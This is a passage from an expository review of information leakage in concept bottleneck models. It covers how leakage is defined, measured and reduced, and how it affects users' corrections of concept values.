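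The gap depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts' meaning. Squeezing the encoder's outputs into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function lowered the accuracy to 89.5%. Someone who saw only the 95.9% and the 99.3% might conclude that the three groups explain nearly everything about the label.

Some of the extra information in a concept layer is irrelevant to the task. Almudévar and colleagues checked whether their CBMs' concept layers contained information about a property that was neither a concept nor relevant to the label, such as an object's vertical position when the task was to name its shape. Knowing the layer's values removed about 7% of the uncertainty about this property in one image dataset and 21% in the other. This information counts as leakage only if it affects the output, but its presence suggests that networks keep extra information even when training doesn't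 encourage it.

### A spare unit for the missing concept

One natural remedy is to give the extra information its own place. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. The label was "yes" if at least two were positive. There were three concepts, one for whether each number was positive, and they left out the third concept.

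They scored their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reader that received the true values of the two remaining concepts had an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%. No reader could do better from those values. When the two concepts agree, which happens half the time, they settle the label, and when they disagree the label depends entirely on the missing concept. (The paper puts the ceiling at about 83%, but that assumes the reader has to guess the third concept every time.)

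A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, so its units must also have carried the third concept. Each unit predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the three concepts were statistically independent.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept and the two labelled units would stop encoding it. The labelled units still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.69. The unlabelled unit's AUC for that concept was $0.4 \pm 0.4$ over repeated runs, which they took to mean that it did not reliably learn the concept. That may be too pessimistic, because an unlabelled unit can use low values for "yes", which would make an AUC near 0 as informative as one near 1. The wide spread suggests that many runs were near 0 or 1.

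Leakage can also occur when the concept set is complete. With all three concepts labelled, each unit still predicted the other two with AUCs of around 0.65. Parisini and colleagues point to another cause, a reader that is too simple for the task. If the label is the XOR of two named concepts, a reader with a single layer of weights can't compute it from their true values. The encoder can then lower the loss by computing part of the answer and adding it to the scores.

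### Uncorrelated scores

Another remedy is *concept whitening*, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020. It makes a layer's dimensions uncorrelated and rotates the layer so that chosen dimensions line up with chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues used it in a network that decided whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but left out "is a 3".

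Most runs failed to align both concepts well, so they examined one that passed the method's own tests. Even in that run, a small network could predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension of the layer with more than 95% accuracy.

They give two reasons. First, each dimension of the layer is a small grid of numbers, and the method's tests reduce this grid to a single value, so they miss any other information in the grid. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In the table of coin flips at the start of this section, the average score is 0.5 whether $y$ is "yes" or "no", so the correlation between score and label is exactly zero, yet the score determines the label completely.

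The 95% shows only what the layer contained. The final part of this network first averaged each grid into one number, so it may not have been able to use much of the hidden information.

### Random concepts, soft and hard

Mahinpei and colleagues then tested concepts that had no meaning. They took pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and set each concept to "yes" if a randomly weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random cutoff. A reader again classified the digits as odd or even, using either an encoder's soft scores or the hard yes-or-no values. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs.

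| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network trained on the pixels reached 99% accuracy. The reader came fairly close using a hundred meaningless soft scores. Hard values carried less information, but the reader still did much better with them than by guessing. Each hard value marks which side of some plane a picture lies on, and enough of them together narrow down where the picture is. Accuracy with hard values stopped improving at around 78%, possibly because the weights were all positive, which made every concept roughly a measure of how much ink the picture contained.

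The same thing happens in the much newer *post-hoc* CBMs, which freeze an existing image network and train a small layer to turn its internal activity into concept scores. A reader then predicts the class from those scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in such models with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts. Models with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random ones.

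They also explain why this should be expected. If the network's internal activity varies along only $m$ directions, $m$ random scores are generally enough to recover the full activity, just as $m$ equations are generally enough to solve for $m$ unknowns. A reader can then apply the network's original classifier to the recovered activity. Their exact proof assumes that the activity lies in a flat $m$-dimensional space and that the scores are soft, since rounding them would make the equations impossible to solve exactly.

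A related check is to shuffle the labels of real concepts, after which a model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this check to a "label-free" CBM, whose concept labels come from other AI models instead of people. The CBM leaked strongly because its reader could get category information from the soft scores.

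### Defining leakage

Researchers distinguish leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat{C}_i$ for whatever the concept layer passes on for it. Espinosa Zarlenga defines *task leakage* as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

which means that the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. In the coin example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. *Inter-concept leakage* is

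$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j),$$

meaning that the score for one concept carries more information about a second concept than the true value of the first one does. The units that predicted a missing or unrelated concept in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments are examples.

Parisini and colleagues define task leakage in the same way. For inter-concept leakage, they compare the scores with each other, and the condition becomes $I(\hat{C}_i; \hat{C}_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose two concepts are unrelated, and each score encodes its own concept correctly but also encodes the result of the same hidden coin flip. The scores then share 1 bit, which is inter-concept leakage under Parisini and colleagues' definition. It is not leakage under Espinosa Zarlenga's, because neither score contains any information about the other concept's true value.

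*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage for the whole layer at once as $I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C)$, the information the scores add about the label once all the true concepts are known. This can give a different result from the inequality when one concept's score also encodes another concept. Suppose the label is "yes" if either of two independent concepts is "yes", and each has a 50% chance of being "yes". The true value of one concept carries 0.31 bits about the label. A score that encodes both concepts carries 0.81 bits, so the inequality counts it as task leakage. Under the whole-layer definition there is no leakage, because the two true concepts already determine the label.

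The inequality can also miss leakage. Take the task with three random numbers, and suppose the unit labelled as the first concept actually outputs the missing third one. The two are equally informative about the label, so the inequality finds no excess. The definition of Makonnen and colleagues gives 0.5 bits. (Concept accuracy would reveal this particular fault at once, but a partial swap would be harder to notice.)

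*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses the term differently again, and describes task leakage as $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$. This means the input contains information about the label that the true concepts lack. Other researchers call this an incomplete concept set. The condition depends on the data rather than the scores, so it holds in the coin example even if the model passes on only hard values and $u$ never reaches the reader.

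These differences help resolve an apparent contradiction about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues write that a hard CBM by definition cannot leak, while Makonnen and colleagues cite the random-concept experiment as evidence that hard concepts do. The hard values in that experiment seem to have been the concepts' own true values. They carried unintended information about odd and even, but no more than the concepts themselves did, so it wasn't leakage under the inequalities.

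Hard *predictions*, however, can carry extra information through the encoder's mistakes. Suppose half the birds of every species are young, and the encoder labels every swan young. Its yes-or-no prediction then carries information about the species, even though a bird's true age carries none.

### What a leaky model's weights suggest

When the reader is a single layer of weights, a user can look up how much each concept counts towards the output. In a leaky model, a large weight shows that the concept's score is useful, but not necessarily that the concept matters for the label, because the score may carry other information. A user who inspected the model for odd and even digits might conclude that resembling a 4 or a 5 determines whether a digit is odd, even though the collection has no 4s or 5s. In a medical example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a score for "increased tremors" that strongly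 predicts Parkinson's disease doesn't show that tremors and the disease are strongly related in the data.

The weights on concepts can also misrank their importance. In the concept-whitening experiment, "is a 1" and "is a 2" mattered equally for deciding whether a digit was less than 4. The final layer gave a weight of 0.874 to the dimension for "is a 1" and 0.056 to the one for "is a 2". Someone reading the weights would think "is a 2" hardly affected the network's decision.

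High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are right either. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested several post-hoc CBMs on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the true concepts and the exact rule linking them to the 36 classes. In one model, the trained reader classified nearly every picture correctly. When they replaced that reader with the exact rule, accuracy fell to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from random guessing. The trained reader had learned to get the right class from scores that did not match the concepts they were labelled with.

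A user who acts on the explanation can make the output worse. In the coin example, a bird with black wings and no $u$ gets a score of 0.7, and the model correctly outputs "yes". If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and sets the score to 1, the output changes to "no", even though the concept was already right. Not all leaky models fail this way, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having when the concepts are incomplete.

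Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so during training the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also overwrite the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

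## Can leakage be measured and removed?

As the coin example showed, a leaky model can look perfect by the usual measures. To detect the leakage, a researcher has to compare the information in the scores with the information in the true concepts, or change something and see how the output responds.

### Estimating the extra information

Nobody can calculate the whole-layer measure of leakage, $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C)$, exactly for a real model, because that would take the true probability of every label for every combination of scores. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training two extra classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the model's scores. A classifier's average logarithmic loss approximates the uncertainty that remains, so the estimate is

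$$\hat{I} = \text{loss}(C) - \text{loss}(C, \hat{C}).$$

The leakage estimate depends on the classifier. In the coin example it should be 1 bit, but a logistic regression would give exactly 0, because it can only add up weighted inputs and neither the score nor the true concept is correlated with the label.

A poor classifier can also make the estimate too high. If the classifier that receives only the true concepts fails to learn how they relate to the label, its failure counts as leakage. If the classifier with more inputs overfits, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for real information. Makonnen and colleagues got some negative values when they tested the method on synthetic data whose leakage they had set themselves. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the true trend most reliably, while random forests often gave negative or nearly constant estimates.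 They generated the concept scores from a formula for most of these tests, but also ran a preliminary test with jointly trained CBMs, in which the estimate fell as $\lambda$ rose, as it should.

A single number for the whole layer doesn't show which predictions depend on leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the same quantity separately for groups of examples, using a decision tree that forms the groups by splitting on one concept at a time. They grow the tree on the true yes-or-no concepts and require a minimum number of examples per group. Then, in each finished group, they replace the concepts used to form it with the model's soft scores and try to split the group again under the same minimum. Examples in a group have the same true values for those concepts, so a split on the soft scores must use information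 beyond those values. They measure leakage as the amount by which that split reduces uncertainty about the label.

With an incomplete set of bird concepts, for instance, their tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The soft score for "solid breast pattern" could separate them, because it was below 0.7 for the red-bellied birds and higher for the red-headed ones.

They also tried the method on handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s described by length, thickness and width, which gave a tree with fifteen groups. With sequential training, soft scores split three of the groups further. The group with the largest gain gained 0.23 bits, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 58%. With joint training, soft scores split six groups, and the same group gained 0.97 bits and reached 81% accuracy.

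Trees are grown one split at a time, so they can miss information that two scores carry only in combination. In a small group, a search over many possible cut-offs will also find some gain by chance.

Parisini and colleagues score task leakage by averaging the excess information over all concepts, and inter-concept leakage by averaging it over all pairs of concepts. They found that these scores correlate with how well a model responds to interventions.

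Averages over single concepts and pairs can miss a leak that takes two scores to read. Suppose two concepts are both unrelated to the label, and half the pictures have some irrelevant detail, such as a bright corner. One concept's score also encodes whether the corner is bright, and the other's also encodes whether that answer matches the label. Neither score alone gives any information about the label, and the scores are unrelated to each other, so both averages are zero. But the two scores together determine the label, so the whole-layer definition gives 1 bit. Training is unlikely to produce a leak this neat, but Mahinpei and colleagues' digit scores, which worked like coordinates, show that information can be spread over several units.

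### A low score for the wrong reason

All of these measures examine the concept scores. None of them checks whether the model used those scores to get its answer.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) encountered this with a synthetic benchmark in *Measuring What Matters*. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, and the researchers know the exact rule that links body parts to type. They trained four kinds of concept model on twelve concepts of the sort human annotators would list, and computed Parisini and colleagues' scores for one training run of each.

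| Model | How it represents a concept | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | one score | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | a list of learned numbers | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | a probability distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | one score | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model encodes the picture once and can predict the label from either that encoding or the concepts. It uses the encoding until someone corrects a concept. Because the prediction doesn't pass through the concept scores, they contain almost nothing extra, and the model seems almost free of leakage. A developer who chose a model by its leakage scores would therefore pick this one first, even though it has the kind of side channel that Koh and colleagues excluded from their definition of a bottleneck.

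Testing the model's output does catch the leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues intervened on each model by replacing its concept probabilities with its own yes-or-no answers. If a model gave a square head a probability of 0.8, they entered "yes". This should not change the output of a model that uses only yes-or-no values, and it did not change the standard CBM's. The energy-based model lost 6 percentage points of accuracy on the robots they intervened on, and 11 points when they trained it on the exact concepts in the rule.

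The standard CBM's leakage score of 0.052 is therefore less worrying than it looks. The extra information either never reaches its reader or does so through mistakes in the yes-or-no values, which this test does not change.

The test can also exaggerate leakage. A score of 0.55 may correctly reflect that the head is hard to make out, and replacing it with "yes" discards that uncertainty. Whether the uncertainty counts as leakage depends on whether the score is meant to represent "square head" or "probability of a square head". A reader may also do badly just because it wasn't trained on such extreme values.

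Another kind of measure tests whether the concepts behind a decision are relevant to it. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises cats partly by "body paint" and "doors", concepts that belong to vehicles. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) introduces a metric for this, *Irrelevant Concept Contribution*, and reports that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the decision. But a relevant concept can still leak. For example, "whiskers" is relevant to recognising a cat, yet its score could also carry information about the sofa in the background.

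### Shuffling the concept labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) describes the shuffled-label check mentioned earlier, which doesn't require estimating information. Each training picture comes with a list of concept labels and a category. The experimenter gives every picture the concept list of another picture, chosen at random, and leaves the categories unchanged. The lists are still realistic, since concepts that usually occur together still do, but they are unrelated to their new pictures. The experimenter then retrains the model and tests it, and any accuracy above chance is leakage.

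A CBM trained on nonsense concept labels scored 1.0% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, when it passed only hard (binary) concept values to its classifier. Also trained on nonsense labels, a *stochastic* CBM, which models how concepts vary together, scored 5.0%, and a label-free CBM scored 65.3%. The same kind of label-free model scored 64.8% with the correct labels, so the nonsense labels did not reduce its accuracy.

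Label-free CBMs normally discard concepts that they can't predict well. This filter would have removed every shuffled concept, so the experiment ran without it. The test therefore shows how much the design can leak when its concepts are meaningless, not how much a model with sensible concepts does leak. A score at chance doesn't rule out leakage either. With shuffled labels, the best prediction for a concept is its overall frequency, which is the same for every picture, so the rounded prediction carries no information about the picture. A hard CBM trained on real labels could still leak through its mistakes.

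Interventions on label-free models with unshuffled labels support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, revealing the true values of 50 randomly chosen concepts lowered the label-free CBM's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised a hard CBM's from 86.8% to 89.3%. Skirzyński and colleagues found a larger drop on 25 species of birds. Correcting every concept lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, while the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. The bird figures come from a single training run. In their robot task, entering a label-free model's own answers lowered its accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and entering the true values lowered it by 5 to 15. Most of the drop therefore came from replacing the soft scores with plain answers, whether or not the answers were right.

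### Why hundreds of concepts are a risk

Label-free CBMs are popular because nobody has to annotate the pictures. A language model writes a list of concepts, and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each concept fits each picture. A concept layer learns to reproduce those scores, and a final layer predicts the category from them. Concepts are easy to produce this way, so the sets tend to be large. The usual ones have 143 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100.

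A common version of CLIP describes each picture with 512 numbers. By the equation-solving argument from the random-concept experiments, about 512 different scores are enough to recover all of them, so a reader with 892 scores can in effect work from CLIP's full description. Wang and Paschke cite earlier studies in which random concepts unrelated to the task kept accuracy high as the number of concepts approached the size of the description.

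The label-free method probably makes leakage worse by rescaling every score to have the same spread before the reader is trained. A concept layer trained on shuffled labels should produce scores that hardly differ from one picture to the next, but rescaling magnifies the small differences, which still depend on the picture.

Rounding the scores is of limited help when there are this many. Even if every answer is true and nothing leaks, 892 yes-or-no answers can together identify a category without any of them being a sensible reason for choosing it.

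One response to leakage is to use fewer concepts per prediction. Researchers track this with the *number of effective concepts*, the average number a model uses for each class, and lower it by penalising the final predictor for using many. But harder tasks need more concepts, so the risk of leakage returns as the number of classes grows.

### Dividing the concepts among many small decisions

Wang and Paschke's *concept flow model* replaces the single concept layer with a tree of small ones, so it keeps a long list of concepts but uses only a few at a time.

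To build the tree, they average CLIP's image embeddings for each category, then repeatedly merge the most similar categories or groups. They remove branching points that separate their branches poorly, and a language model names the remaining groups. Language models also propose concepts for each category, and each branching point keeps those that best separate the categories. One branching point might distinguish animals from vehicles, and another, further down, cats from dogs.

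At each branching point $v$, the model computes the scores of that point's own concepts and turns them into a probability for each branch. The probability of a category $l$ is the product of the probabilities along the path that leads to it, adjusted by a learned factor $b_l$:

$$p(l \mid x) = b_l \prod_{(v \to v') \,\in\, \text{path}(l)} p_{v \to v'}(x).$$

The concept "doors" can help decide between cars and ships, but it has no influence on the choice between cats and dogs if it isn't among the concepts used for that choice.

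Spreading concepts over branching points should make random ones less useful. Suppose a model has 500 random concepts and the description has 512 numbers. A reader that receives all 500 scores can recover nearly everything. If the model spreads the concepts over 50 branching points, each point gets ten, and ten random directions out of 512 preserve on average only about 2% of the squared distance between any two pictures. Wang and Paschke report a theoretical analysis and experiments in which their design gained less accuracy from random concepts than a flat CBM did, but matched its accuracy when both used the same number of meaningful concepts.

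The tree limits how much can leak at each step, but it doesn't stop leakage. The scores are still soft and come from CLIP, so ten of them can carry more information than the ten concepts they stand for, and telling two branches apart takes much less information than telling 100 categories apart. The method also depends on CLIP grouping the categories sensibly, and Wang and Paschke expect that a person will need to check the tree in specialised fields.

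### Hard concepts that depend on one another

Passing on only yes-or-no values stops the reader from using the encoder's confidence. The same can be done in *typed decision models*, which Skirzyński and colleagues describe as a recent use of the bottleneck design. In these, a language model answers fixed questions, giving a probability for each possible answer, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. The bottleneck is hard if the rule receives only the answers, without their probabilities.

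Rounding also discards legitimate information. Suppose a blurry photograph shows a bird whose crown and throat are either both black or both white, with equal probability. A model that predicts the two concepts separately gives each a 50% chance of being black. If it then draws a yes-or-no value for each, half the time it gets a mismatched pair that no species in the data has.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the concepts hard but predict them one after another, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

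$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}).$$

After such a model samples "black" for the crown, it almost always samples "black" for the throat. The model also has a bypass of unlabelled hard units for information that the named concepts lack.

On the 200-species bird task, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* lists this *autoregressive* design at 69.2%, a figure taken from an earlier paper, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard CBM and 67.5% for a soft one. On CIFAR-10 it scored 68.9%, about the same as the hard CBM and slightly below the soft one's 69.6%. The autoregressive design is slower, because it can't predict a concept until it has predicted all the earlier ones. Interventions are also awkward, because if a user corrects the tenth concept, the model can adjust the later ones directly but needs repeated sampling to update the first nine.

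The latent-class model avoids the fixed order. It assumes that pictures fall into unnamed types and that the concepts are independent within each type. Suppose half the people in a set of portraits are dressed up (the numbers are invented). Of these, 80% wear earrings and 80% wear a necklace, while 20% of everyone else wear earrings and 20% wear a necklace. Before any correction, the chance of a necklace is 50%. When a user confirms the earrings, the chance that the person is dressed up rises to 80%, and the chance of a necklace rises to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. The update is exact and takes a few milliseconds, compared with roughly a second for the stochastic CBM.

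This model reached 72.4% accuracy on the birds and 71.5% on CIFAR-10, so a model with hard concepts doesn't have to be less accurate than one with soft concepts. After five corrections, its accuracy on the birds was 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard CBM. The bird data make it look somewhat better than it is, because every bird of a species has the same list of features and a few correct answers are often enough to identify the whole list.

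Even hard concepts can leak a little information. These models draw several sets of yes-or-no values from their predicted probabilities and average the resulting outputs. The average depends on the probabilities, so scores of 0.9 and 0.7 can lead to different outputs even though both mean "yes". In the coin example, averaging would let a hard model get three of the four rows right, while the true concept alone allows only two. The latent-class model showed no sign of this leakage in the shuffled-label test on CIFAR-100, where it scored exactly 1.0%.

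### Confining the leakage or removing it

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's trees can limit leakage as well as measure it. Their *mixed* CBM predicts from the tree of hard concepts and uses soft scores only in groups that the hard concepts leave unresolved. A user can tell from the path whether a particular prediction relied on a soft score.

The deliberately incomplete concept set contained only 45 of the 112 bird concepts. A tree with hard concepts classified 46.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.4% for the mixed version with a separately trained encoder and 55.6% for a tree that could use soft scores everywhere. With a jointly trained encoder, the mixed version did slightly better still, at about 56%, but its scores no longer reflected the encoder's confidence in each concept, which makes a split at 0.7 hard to interpret. An unrestricted network scored 84.4%.

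Almudévar and colleagues propose a *minimal* CBM, which adds the requirement that ordinary training lacks. Once the concept $C_j$ is known, the unit $Z_j$ should carry no further information about the picture:

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0.$$

A network can't minimise this quantity directly, but it can minimise an upper bound on it, which is known as a variational loss. Let $q(z_j \mid c_j)$ be a learned guess at how the unit behaves for each value of its concept. Then

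$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\big],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In effect, the loss pulls every picture with black wings towards one common distribution of scores, and every picture without them towards another.

Suppose each score in the coin example includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two "yes" scores were 0.9 and 0.7, so the best common target is 0.8. Each score incurs a penalty of $0.1^2/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 0.5$ in natural units, or about 0.72 bits, and moving both scores to 0.8 removes it. The encoder also can't keep leaking information by using smaller differences, as it could with only the ordinary concept loss. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99 would incur almost no penalty, but their difference would be too small relative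 to the noise for the reader to use.

Almudévar and colleagues report that these models enforce a real bottleneck and respond better to interventions than the alternatives they tried. But whatever the training method, if the units carry nothing beyond the true concepts, the reader can't be more accurate than those concepts allow, which in the coin example means being right half the time. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this often sacrifices too much accuracy.

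## Is leakage harmful when the concepts are incomplete?

How much accuracy a bottleneck loses without leakage depends on its concept set. If the set is *incomplete*, knowing the value of every concept isn't always enough to determine the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept sets are incomplete, because annotating every training picture is expensive and developers can't easily foresee which concepts a task will need. A model without a concept for scales, for instance, will have difficulty recognising reptiles. Taking concepts from a language model doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their own developers' tests. The set of 112 bird features is complete only because Koh and colleagues gave each species its own fixed list of features.

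A developer with an incomplete set of concepts can accept lower accuracy or let the missing information reach the reader some other way. The second choice means accepting leakage, and critics object that corrections then have unpredictable effects and that users misread what the model relies on. They also worry about shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the training data that a model can exploit without this showing in its named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are dangerous but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. Shortcuts do originate there, but people choose concept models largely to see what a decision rests on, and a shortcut in an unnamed channel defeats that purpose.

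### A separate place for the missing information

In the biopsy example, a doctor who corrected the tumour grade also erased the leaked information about whether the cancer had spread. A bypass could hold that information in separate units that a correction doesn't change. *Concept embedding models* do something similar within each concept. They represent a concept by a list of numbers that depends on the picture, and a correction replaces this list with another that can also carry extra information.

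Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Write $\bar{C}_i$ for the part of concept $i$'s representation that a correction changes, $R_i$ for the rest of it, and $R$ for all these remaining parts together. (In a model with a bypass, every concept shares the same $R$.) The first condition, *sufficiency*, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

which means that $R$ holds everything the picture reveals about the label beyond the concepts. The second, *localization*, is

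$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ stands for all the concepts except $i$. The idea is that whatever a concept contributes to the label should sit in the part that a user can change.

The formula doesn't quite capture this idea. In the coin example, where $y = c \;\text{XOR}\; u$, the ideal model keeps $c$ in its concept unit and $u$ in the bypass. That model fails the localization condition, because $c$ carries 0 bits about the label on its own and 1 bit once $u$ is known.

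To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values, leaves the bypass $r(x)$ as it is, and penalises the reader for getting the label wrong:

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_Y\big(f(c,\, r(x)),\, y\big).$$

Independent training does the same thing without a bypass. The link to sufficiency is short. A reader that receives the true concepts and $R$ can't get its average logarithmic loss below

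$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training can't change the first term on the right, so the only way to lower this limit is to put more of the missing information into $R$.

This derivation assumes localization, which could fail in principle. The encoder could store a second copy of "black wings" in the bypass and the reader could use only that copy, so correcting the concept would do nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simpler solutions, and that using a true value already in the concept unit is simpler than learning to store it again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, an ordinary network was trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ applied to 22 of its units and no penalty for predicting concepts wrongly. The units still came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

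### Twenty-two concepts and 500 extra units

The main test used the bird photographs with an incomplete concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly chose 7 of the 28 feature groups to keep, which left 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which should leak very little, identified 47.61% of the birds. A model with the same concepts and a bypass of 500 unlabelled units, trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, identified 73.31%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

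The model with the bypass also improved when it received true concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, a model with the same large bypass hardly benefited from corrections. With the complete set of 112 concepts, even models trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ improved, although some only slightly. Leakage therefore reduced the benefit of corrections most when the concept set was incomplete.

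The extra loss term can't help if a correction destroys the leaked information. On a set of animal pictures, using only 9 of the 85 concepts, jointly trained CBMs without a bypass were at first more accurate than independent ones, but lost accuracy as they received corrections. A bypass can also let a model memorise the pictures when there are few of them to train on. For a task with 717 kinds of scene and about 20 pictures of each, Espinosa Zarlenga tried to prevent this in some models by randomly switching off 75% of the bypass units at each training step.

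Espinosa Zarlenga last compared how the readers in the two bird models used the concepts. Each reader was a single layer of weights, so the comparison used the five largest weights for each species. On average, the bypass model shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, and a bypass model trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01 with the independent model. By this measure, the leaky bypass model used concepts much as the independent model did. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense such a model is less interpretable, and calls most objections of this kind unfalsifiable.

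### Can a person follow the prediction?

A list of the largest weights leaves out most of what determines the output. A unit's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the bypass units have no such limit, and there are 500 of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the top five concepts each add 2 points to a species' score and each bypass unit adds 0.05. Those concepts then add 10 points and the bypass adds 25, even though the five largest weights may all belong to concepts.

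The bypass appears to have mattered a great deal. The leaky model's accuracy was 25.7 percentage points higher than the strict model's, so at least a quarter of all the test birds were ones that the leaky model identified correctly and the strict model got wrong. For those birds, the 22 concepts did not lead to the right species, at least as the strict model predicted and used them. A user of the leaky model would see accurate concepts and a correct answer, but could not tell that the concepts did not determine the answer.

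Espinosa Zarlenga replies first that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts often explain their own judgements only partially. This seems right, as long as users know that the explanation is partial. The second reply is that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But this confuses the model's prediction with the true label. In a strict bottleneck, the 22 scores fully determine the output, right or wrong, and a user can recompute it from them. The scores just can't fully explain why the bird belongs to its actual species.

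So the leaky model is more accurate, but its user can no longer account for every output. That is probably a good trade for a birdwatcher who wants a good classifier with some features to correct, but it isn't for an auditor who has to check that a decision didn't depend on forbidden information, because that information could be in the bypass.

### When a correction makes the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga was later among the researchers who showed that the two conditions for benign leakage aren't enough. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define *intervention harm* as the change in average loss when a user corrects a set of concepts $S$:

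$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average loss after the corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the average loss before them. A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse.

Their theorem states that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as anyone likes. The proof constructs an example. Take a known concept $C$ and a missing factor $U$, both fair coin flips, and let the label be the number $Y = C + 10U$. The encoder gets $C$ wrong 1% of the time. The bypass stores whether $U$ differs from the *predicted* concept, $Z = \hat{C} \;\text{XOR}\; U$, and the reader reverses this to recover $U$:

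$$f(\hat{C}, Z) = \hat{C} + 10\,(\hat{C} \;\text{XOR}\; Z).$$

Suppose that $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the correct label is 1, but the encoder predicts $\hat{C} = 0$. The bypass then stores 0, and the output is 0, which is off by 1. If a user corrects the concept to 1, the bypass still holds 0. The reader decodes $U = 1$ from the mismatch between the two values and outputs 11, which is off by 10 even though the concept is now correct.

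In this example, the bypass falls only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires, yet correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large, however rarely the encoder errs.

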